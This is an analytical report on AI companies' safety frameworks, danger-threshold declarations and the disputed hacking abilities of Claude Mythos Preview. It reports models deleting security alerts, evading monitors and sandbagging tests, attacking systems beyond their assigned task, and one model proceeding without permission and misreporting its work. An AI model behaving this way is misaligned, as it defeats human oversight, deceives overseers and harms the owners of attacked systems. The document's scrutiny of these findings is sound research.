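| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The scores involve judgement, so a difference of a point or two isn't meaningful. They also measure what companies promise rather than how well the promises work. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

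Google DeepMind was the only company whose framework covered all four risk areas that Stelling and colleagues looked for, including harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation in its update of 22 September, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. The two companies therefore came to opposite conclusions about much the same risk. Google DeepMind lost points for discretionary wording, such as that its framework "may be updated if deemed necessary". Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, adds "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

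Meta explained better than most companies how a catastrophe could happen. In one of its scenarios, an AI system carries out an entire break-in to a company's well-protected network without human help. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its own five criteria, so one company's definition of a serious harm can spread to others. According to Stelling and colleagues, neither company explains why the categories it excludes fail the criteria.

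The draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 didn't. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. Stelling and colleagues don't establish why xAI removed the thresholds, but the removal meant that nobody could accuse the company of breaching them.

A company can also exclude a model from safety reporting by saying it is not a "frontier" model. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI gave this reason for releasing GPT-4.1 to customers in April 2025 without a safety report.

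### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that on 18 August 2026 the company announced it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments: a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI declared Astra Critical under the existing framework. It does not appear to have published a new version by late November.

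Version 2 contains no standard for safeguards at the Critical level and tells OpenAI to halt development until it has specified one. OpenAI set out its safeguards for that level in *Path to Astra*, the post announcing that Astra had reached it. The safeguards may be good, and some take substantial computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. But OpenAI wrote the standard when it already had a model to release, so outsiders couldn't compare Astra's safeguards with a requirement set in advance.

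OpenAI's description of its review process has also changed. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews every release the framework covers. In a November 2026 blog post, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. That could just be loose wording, and the rewritten framework will show whether the review is still compulsory.

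## "As a precaution" and "cannot rule out": how danger thresholds are declared

Once a safety framework names a dangerous capability, someone has to decide whether a model has it. In the first four announcements below, Anthropic and OpenAI said they could not show that their models lacked such a capability, but did not claim that the models had it.

| Date | Model | Declaration | Main safeguards |
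|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic can't rule out that it needs the third level of protection | Filters for biological weapons; tighter security for the model's files |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treats it as High in biology, as a precaution | Monitoring of all traffic; bans |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI can't rule out High in cybersecurity | Monitoring; identity checks for some users |
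| 7 August 2026 | Astra | OpenAI can't rule out Critical in cybersecurity | Pause of internal work that lacked new security controls |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | OpenAI believes it meets Critical | Restricted access; monitoring that can stop the model |

### Two declarations about biology

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are sets of protections rather than grades of danger. Under the policy in force in May 2025, a model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also needed ASL-3 if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold.

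Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tasks that stand in for weapons work, including acquiring a virus. Some outside experts who tried to misuse it found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, improved more modestly and did not come close to the threshold. Anthropic also judged the evidence sufficient to rule out the need for the fourth safety level for Opus 4.

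The new filters read what users wrote and what Opus 4 answered, and at first blocked only material related to biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for "universal jailbreaks", methods of prompting that reliably get around a model's protections. It also limited how fast data could leave its secure systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the model's very large files and Anthropic would have a better chance of noticing. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

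Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI treated it as High in biology but said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions, it did no better than o3. Seven biosecurity experts spent three to five hours each with a version trained not to refuse. They thought it could considerably help graduate students with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

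OpenAI's main argument was that its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and several small improvements could together take a model over the threshold. This reasoning corrects the mistake OpenAI made with GPT-2, when it compared each version mostly with the previous one. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and used one program to check all its traffic for biology. A second program then determined whether the agent's answer was safe to show.

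### When a precaution is worth its cost

Switching on a safeguard without proof of danger can make sense. Suppose that a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss L, and that the chance of the loss without it is p. The expected loss is then p × L, so the safeguard is worth having when:

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If a filter costs $50 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion (both figures are invented), the break-even chance of the loss (C/L) is 0.5%. A company that puts the chance at 2% should switch on the filter, even though it is 98% confident that the loss won't happen, because it would be paying $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $200 million. If the filter prevented only half the loss, the break-even chance would rise to 1%.

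"Cannot rule out" can therefore be the right basis for a decision about a model that is probably harmless. Taken literally, though, the phrase applies to almost any model, since no test can show that the probability of danger is zero. It is useful only if the company has decided how unlikely a danger must be to count as ruled out. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies in their study below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, so a reader can't tell whether "cannot rule out" refers to a chance of one in three or one in three thousand.

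The rule's result also depends on whose losses are counted. The company bears much of the burden of the safeguard, which uses computing power and annoys customers, while most of the harm from an epidemic would fall on other people. If the company counted only a tenth of the loss in the example, it would switch on the filter only when the chance reached 5%, although society would want it on at 0.5%.

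### One trial, two descriptions

A trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) shows how the burden of proof can change the description of a single result. In the trial, 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some with only the internet. On the main endpoint, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant. The groups were about equal in size, so it amounts to roughly four people against five.

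A later analysis estimated that AI help made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a single task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a lower chance of success with AI help and a chance more than twice as high.

A company could truthfully write either that a randomised trial found no significant benefit from AI, if it wanted to reassure people, or that the trial could not rule out a large benefit, if it wanted to justify a filter. The first description is easier to misread, because a trial of this size would miss a true doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% about three times in four.

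The C/L rule lets decision-makers use the whole range. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a ratio scale, there is about a 13% chance that AI more than doubles success on a task. The chance of an attack also depends on whether someone wants to carry one out and can complete all the other steps. But if the possible loss is large enough, a 13% chance of substantial help still matters, even though the best single estimate is modest and the main result was null.

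In 2026 Anthropic reported that a lower chemical and biological threshold, for help with known weapons, had been reached, but that a higher one, for novel weapons, had not. Reporting that the lower threshold had been reached went further than the Opus 4 announcement, because it was a finding about what a model can do, whereas the earlier announcement admitted uncertainty. The conclusion about the higher threshold depends partly on how Anthropic interprets it, since the company had conceded in April that many models would already pass it if it were read literally.

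### GPT-5.3-Codex: three tests that can only clear a model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains most clearly how a company can arrive at "cannot rule out". OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that all of them had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill and called passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so failing any test rules out High, but passing them all does not confirm it.

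GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first to pass all three. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. In one attack it set off alarms, found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log file, and used it to delete the alerts. It scored 90% on the consistency test and its predecessor scored 87%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 (34 problems with three attempts each). OpenAI had kept the predecessor below High because it wasn't consistent enough, so if this test decided the new model's rating, the rating could have been due to luck.

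There was also evidence against a High rating. The simulated networks had fewer defences than a well-protected company would have. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested the model on a set of realistic multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them. "Cannot rule out" is a fair summary of results like these. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it "can rule out" High for AI self-improvement.

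OpenAI responded with monitoring and sent some risky requests to a less capable model. Any logged-in user could still use the advanced hacking capabilities, but frequent users had to verify their identity.

### Astra: from doubt to a finding

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August, the day after the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI published no scores with it, so outsiders could not check the conclusion. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning during training and testing. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

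On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed that Astra "meets" the threshold, and this time it described the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

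OpenAI had much stronger evidence for Astra than for GPT-5.3-Codex, because Astra did the kind of thing the threshold describes, so the change from "cannot rule out" to "meets" reflected a real difference. OpenAI still had to use judgement, since the threshold requires working attacks on "many" critical systems and the announcement describes only a few.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, Astra refuses harmful requests more reliably than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests with known methods of bypassing its protections, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance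 of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, including monitoring that can stop a task.

That monitoring depends partly on reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to try, and could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate users' long tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

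### How a precaution becomes a verdict

Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) says in its headline that ChatGPT agent "raises" the risk, but in its first sentence that it "might". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* (2025) called the agent "a high bio-risk tool", when OpenAI was treating it as High capability. Fortune (2025), however, quoted an OpenAI staff member who said "we can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on biosecurity, was also careful, explaining the label as OpenAI's belief that there was "a risk" the agent could help novices.

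Replacing "capability" with "risk" loses an important distinction. OpenAI rates a model's capability before taking safeguards into account, and some of its testers used a version of ChatGPT agent trained not to refuse. A model with a High capability can therefore pose little risk to the public if its safeguards work. A reader who takes the label as a description of the product may also miss that the capability would become available if a safeguard failed.

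The companies add to the confusion. OpenAI wrote in its card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it was treating the model "as High risk" in biology. According to Fortune (2026), Altman posted when the model came out that it was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", although OpenAI had written in the card that it had no definitive evidence of that.

A company can also drop the qualification as it repeats the label. OpenAI used almost the same precautionary sentence for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. When it later extended the High label to an everyday model, GPT-5.5 Instant, it introduced the decision without mentioning doubt or precaution. Later models may well deserve the label more, but a reader can't tell from the label alone whether the evidence has improved or the company has just stopped repeating the qualification.

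In a comment on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader was "slightly confused" about how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Anthropic would apply the same safeguards in both cases, but it would claim to know what the model can do only in the first.

### Who decides, and who checks

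The companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object that private companies "must not be the only ones deciding what is 'safe enough'". They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check the results, much as independent bodies do for food and drugs.

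Some claims are hard for outsiders to check. The post *ChatGPT Agent* argues that OpenAI's security standard for High models is so vague that a claim to have met it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". The companies' internal checks are also weak, at least as documented. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies no credit for involving internal auditors.

In the companies' defence, they have published evidence that could be used to argue their models should have been rated lower. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's most realistic attacks, and that experts doubted whether inexperienced people could succeed with ChatGPT agent. The companies also gave the higher ratings without proof that the models warranted them, whereas a company that only wanted to avoid the cost of safeguards would have waited for proof.

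But companies may find it easier to declare a threshold crossed once their safeguards are ready. Anthropic had been preparing for ASL-3 since it launched the previous model. Before GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. Preparing early is sensible, but as a result these declarations don't show what a company would do if it found a dangerous capability and had no safeguards for it. Astra is better evidence of this, because OpenAI had to delay parts of its development while it strengthened its protections.

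Outside testing is most valuable when it finds something the company's tests missed. In one OpenAI test, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems, instead of doing its assigned task, in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran different simulations and found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. Both findings can be true, since a model may behave safely in one situation and not in another. OpenAI's test alone would have made Astra look safer than its predecessor in this respect. The institute could publish its result but had no power to block the release.

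### The release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was more persistent with difficult tasks than its predecessor, but it sometimes went ahead without asking for permission or misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

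This is evidence that OpenAI's standards can stop a product as well as add filters to it. The decision came the day before the company's developer conference, an obvious occasion to promote a new model. But GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of what it tended to do, whereas the High and Critical thresholds concern what a model can do. Jain gave no score or pass mark in the remarks that Rai and Mint quote, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

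The C/L rule also suggests that this was one of the easier releases to stop. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so by holding back its successor the company gave up an improvement but still had a flagship product.

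## Claude Mythos Preview: claims about hacking ability and what tests showed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to sell to the public, largely because of the model's skill at breaking into software. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), contains four claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Subject | What Anthropic claimed |
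|---|---|
| Flaws found | Mythos had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", and no major operating system or web browser was free of them |
| Skill | AI models can "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws, and Mythos is "a leap" |
| Autonomy | Mythos found nearly all of the flaws "entirely autonomously, without any human steering" |
| Consequences | Such abilities will soon spread, and the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" |

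Anthropic made the model available to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model reads and $125 per million it writes. That is five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models, according to *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible*.

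These terms fit either a sincere warning, since Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, or a sales campaign, since companies that build their security work around free credits may later pay for the model.

Schneier (2026) wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic had decided Mythos was "too dangerous to release to the public", nearly the same phrase newspapers had used for GPT-2. Anthropic's own wording was less final, as it said it wanted customers eventually to use "Mythos-class models at scale" once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

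### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a tool that takes advantage of it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, compares finding a vulnerability to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and developing an exploit to making the pick that opens it. An attacker has to do both. A defender often needs only to find the flaw, although a working exploit proves that it is real and worth fixing quickly.

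In April, Anthropic put the most emphasis on the flaws that Mythos had found. Six weeks later, in the Anthropic post *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that "what concerned us most" was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. By then, much of the public argument was about whether cheaper models could find the same flaws. Even if they could, that would not address Anthropic's main reason for restricting Mythos.

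The difference also affects which safeguards make sense. If many models can find flaws, attackers will find them whether or not Anthropic restricts Mythos, and software makers should scan their code now with whatever model they can get. If few models can write exploits well, restricting the best one gives defenders more time, but this helps only if software makers fix the flaws and users install the fixes.

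### Thousands of flaws

Anthropic could describe very few of the flaws in April, because the software's makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. The technical post that accompanied the announcement, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), instead gave results for a sample of 198 of the model's reports that security contractors had checked. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

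Carlini and colleagues wrote that if these results held for the remaining reports, Mythos had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. They acknowledged that they were "unable to state with certainty" that the unchecked flaws were that serious. Anthropic left that qualification out of its main announcement and presented the thousands of severe flaws as fact.

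With 198 reports, the sampling error on the 89% figure is only four or five percentage points either way. How the reports were selected matters more, because Anthropic sent human reviewers the flaws it considered most severe, and the 198 may not resemble the thousands that nobody had checked.

Anthropic also published hashes of some of the secret reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document later that produces the same code. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can use its hash to confirm that the company already had the report in April. Until then, nobody can tell from the hash what a report contains, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could even be empty.

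Better evidence came from the companies that make the software. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* attributes 271 of them to Mythos. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Hundreds of genuine bugs in one product make a total in the thousands believable, even if some prove less serious than Anthropic thought.

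Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collected public evidence on the model in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It counted the high-severity and critical flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The increase coincided with both Mythos and a great deal of new spending. Anthropic's search of the operating system OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000, so $100 million in credits would pay for at least 5,000 such searches. OpenAI was funding similar work through its Daybreak programme. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws, so Epoch AI considers it unclear how much better Mythos is at finding flaws for a given amount of money.

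One of Anthropic's own tests comes closer to a fair comparison. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source software. The two older models each caused at most about 275 minor crashes, while Mythos caused 595. If a Mythos run used as many tokens as an Opus run, it cost five times as much, so Opus might have produced more minor crashes for the same money. Budget is a weaker explanation for Mythos's ten complete takeovers of a program, because neither older model managed any.

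### One flaw in curl

The software tool curl transfers data over networks and runs in phones, cars and servers. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, by curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2026), describes how someone with access to Mythos used it to examine 178,000 lines of curl's code. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about limitations that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

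The report also described about twenty bugs that were not security flaws, nearly all of them genuine. But Stenberg had seen other AI tools lead to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more security flaws. He saw no evidence that Mythos found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree", and concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing". He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find and that Mythos might do much better on other software.

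SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that a later release of curl fixed 18 security flaws, the most in any curl update, although none was worse than medium severity. This makes it less likely that the Mythos scan found so little because curl had almost no flaws left. The security company AISLE found several of the 18 with its own AI system. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, wrote in a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that AISLE had found six flaws in curl after the Mythos scan.

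Stenberg doesn't know how much computing the Mythos scan used, and a repeat might have turned up different flaws. The security company Tenable spent more than 500 hours testing the model. Its *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs. The curl case shows that a Mythos scan can miss real flaws, but it is much weaker evidence about what several scans would find, or about software that has been examined less thoroughly than curl.

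### What small models could find

AISLE had already published the best-known challenge to Anthropic's account. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws from Anthropic's announcement, isolated the code that contained them and gave it to mostly small and cheap models. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one model fully worked out a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and the prompt had specified which part of the code's arithmetic to consider.

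A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw when given the corrected code. Fort tested six models on that code, three times each. They raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time.

As with the detectors for GPT-2's text, false alarms can outnumber real finds when real cases are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small, self-contained pieces of code), ten of them flawed, and a model flags all ten but also flags two-thirds of the others. Its users would receive 6,660 false reports along with the ten real ones. The model would probably do better on ordinary code than on corrected functions, which still look very much like the flawed ones, but somebody would have to check a lot of reports. Fort agrees that false alarms are a serious problem, and argues that the system around a model, which narrows the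 search and checks the results and is the kind of product AISLE sells, matters more than the model.

Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning products, got a contrary result in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). The company gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, and ran each model eight times per file. None gave a completely correct answer for either flaw.

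The models did better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function. For FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the nature of the flaw in all eight runs. For OpenBSD, Opus identified all three parts of the problem in one run and two parts in the other seven.

AISLE's experiment shows that once someone has found the right piece of code, even a cheap model can often explain what is wrong with it. Fort points out that the experiment can't show that the same model would have found that code among hundreds of thousands of files. Semgrep's experiment suggests that finding the code was a large part of the work.

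But Semgrep did not run Mythos under the same conditions, so we can't tell from its results how much better Mythos is. Eight runs could also easily miss a flaw that a model finds only rarely. If a model had a one-in-fifty chance of finding a flaw in each run (an invented figure), it would find nothing in eight runs 85% of the time. Anthropic itself needed a large search to find the OpenBSD flaw. The setup matters too. Opus 4.6 missed that flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, but The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Opus reproduced it in all three runs of a separate replication by Vidoc.

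Neither company tested whether its models could build a working exploit. Fort asked the models to explain how an attack might work, and several gave plausible plans, which he didn't run. He accepts that a model like Mythos may have a real advantage in building complicated exploits.

### The leap in writing exploits

The benchmarks available in April were too easy to measure a large improvement in hacking ability. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic later reported a score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which almost halved the gap. Epoch AI suspects the best models had in effect reached the highest score possible on this test.

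Researchers soon published harder tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives a model descriptions of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions, covers 898 known flaws in a wider range of software. In both tests, the model has to turn a flaw into an attack that runs the attacker's own code.

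| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Firefox test, working exploits | 181 | 2 for Opus 4.6, in several hundred attempts |
| ExploitBench, flaws fully exploited | 21 of 41 | 0 for every other model with the same software |
| ExploitGym, intended flaws exploited | 157 of 898 | 15 for Opus 4.6 |

The Firefox and ExploitGym tests both switched off protections that an attacker would normally have to get past. ExploitBench left them on, so its result is the most relevant to real attacks. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on the two academic tests, and the ExploitBench team checked Anthropic's records. On ExploitGym, Mythos was one of two models that could often exploit flaws in Linux, which suggests a competitor was not far behind in that area.

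Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace, a model this good would have arrived in about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

These results are good evidence of a leap in Mythos's ability to write exploits, but the size of the leap is uncertain. If the true figure for Mythos is near three months, it was barely further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5. Much of the improvement also comes from four tests, and Anthropic itself ran Mythos on three of them.

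Epoch AI also found that some people comparing Mythos with GPT-5.5 had used results from different versions of Mythos. An early version was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The "striking leap" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos refers to benchmark scores in general, so a defender can't tell from the card which skill improved most.

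The security company XBOW found Mythos substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible flaws in source code, but thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most uses because it cost much less. That price difference may matter to an ordinary software company but not to a government planning one important attack.

### Autonomy in a simulated network

The phrase "without any human steering" describes what the model did after Anthropic's researchers had started a run. The researchers chose the software, built an isolated environment with the necessary tools, and gave the model a one-paragraph instruction to find a flaw. They had the model rank files by how likely each was to contain one, started a separate run on each promising file, and used another run to filter the results. The model did the hard technical work alone, but within this procedure, which experts had designed.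 People then checked the most serious reports.

Anthropic had some evidence about less skilled users. Engineers there with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. This matters for a threat model because such people far outnumber expert hackers. However, Anthropic doesn't report how often this worked, and its engineers know more about using AI models than most people do.

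The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Mythos could carry out a longer attack on its own. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed all the steps in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

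Mythos's advantage was in keeping a long attack going, and the difference was much smaller on short tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos completed more than 85% of AISI's "apprentice"-level tests, about the same as other leading models.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. At Anthropic's prices, using all of them would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discounts, depending on how many the model wrote. With three successes in ten attempts, a successful takeover would cost between about $8,000 and $42,000. An expert charging $200 an hour (an invented rate) would charge $4,000 for the same 20 hours. On these assumptions Mythos would cost more than an expert, but an attacker could run hundreds of copies at once and would not have to find an expert willing to commit a crime.

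The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also gave Mythos network access and explicitly told it to attack, so the test did not measure whether a model will attack systems when nobody has asked it to. The incidents of July 2026 made that question urgent.

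In May, AISI published results for a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed the company network in six of ten attempts and a second network, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Shah wrote that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities" since its launch. But Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one Anthropic had released to its partners on 7 April. The model hadn't improved in that month; AISI had tested an early version first and the stronger, released version later.

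An increase from three to six successes in ten attempts could easily be chance, so the result on the second network is better evidence that the versions differ. In February, AISI had estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, compared with eight months in its November estimate. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" the faster rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, but it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

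### How serious the fallout could be

Anthropic's warning of severe fallout is a forecast of what would happen if many people had a model like Mythos. In the company's technical post, though, Carlini and colleagues expect such models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, after a difficult period first. Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos to be widely available within six to twelve months of late May.

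Sceptics replied that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public and no catastrophe had followed. Mythos is much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, which weakens this argument. The restrictions on Mythos also prevent a direct test, because a summer without a catastrophe could mean either that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger or that the restrictions and the fixes had worked.

The danger depends partly on how quickly people install fixes, because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos could write a working exploit without help, given only the public description of a flaw and the change that repaired it. In one case this took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Carlini and colleagues write that this work has usually taken a skilled researcher days or weeks.

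As an invented example, suppose a bank takes 30 days to install a fix and an attacker needs ten days to write the exploit. The bank is exposed for 20 days. If the attacker needs only one day, the bank is exposed for 29 days. If the bank then cuts its installation time to five days, the exposure falls to four days. The bank can install fixes faster without knowing whether Mythos or some other model wrote the exploit.

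### What regulators and software makers did

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, published a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury on 15 May. The three wrote that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models "are already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", with greater speed and scale and at lower cost. This claim is broader than AISI's conclusion in April, which covered only weakly defended systems.

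AISI could not tell whether Mythos would get past good defences, and the regulators' sentence does not mention this uncertainty. *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, softens the claim to "may already exceed".

The overstatement probably did little harm, because the regulators asked for measures that most firms needed anyway. They wanted boards to understand the risks. They also wanted firms to find and fix more flaws faster, manage supplier risks, and use automated defences against automated attacks. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) adds that firms should be able to prevent, contain and respond to attacks.

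RegAlert's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026) says the regulators "require" these measures. Baker McKenzie explains that the statement contains no new rules but signals how supervisors expect firms to apply the existing ones. A bank that ignores the statement could still get into trouble, because its supervisor may judge its defences against the new expectations.

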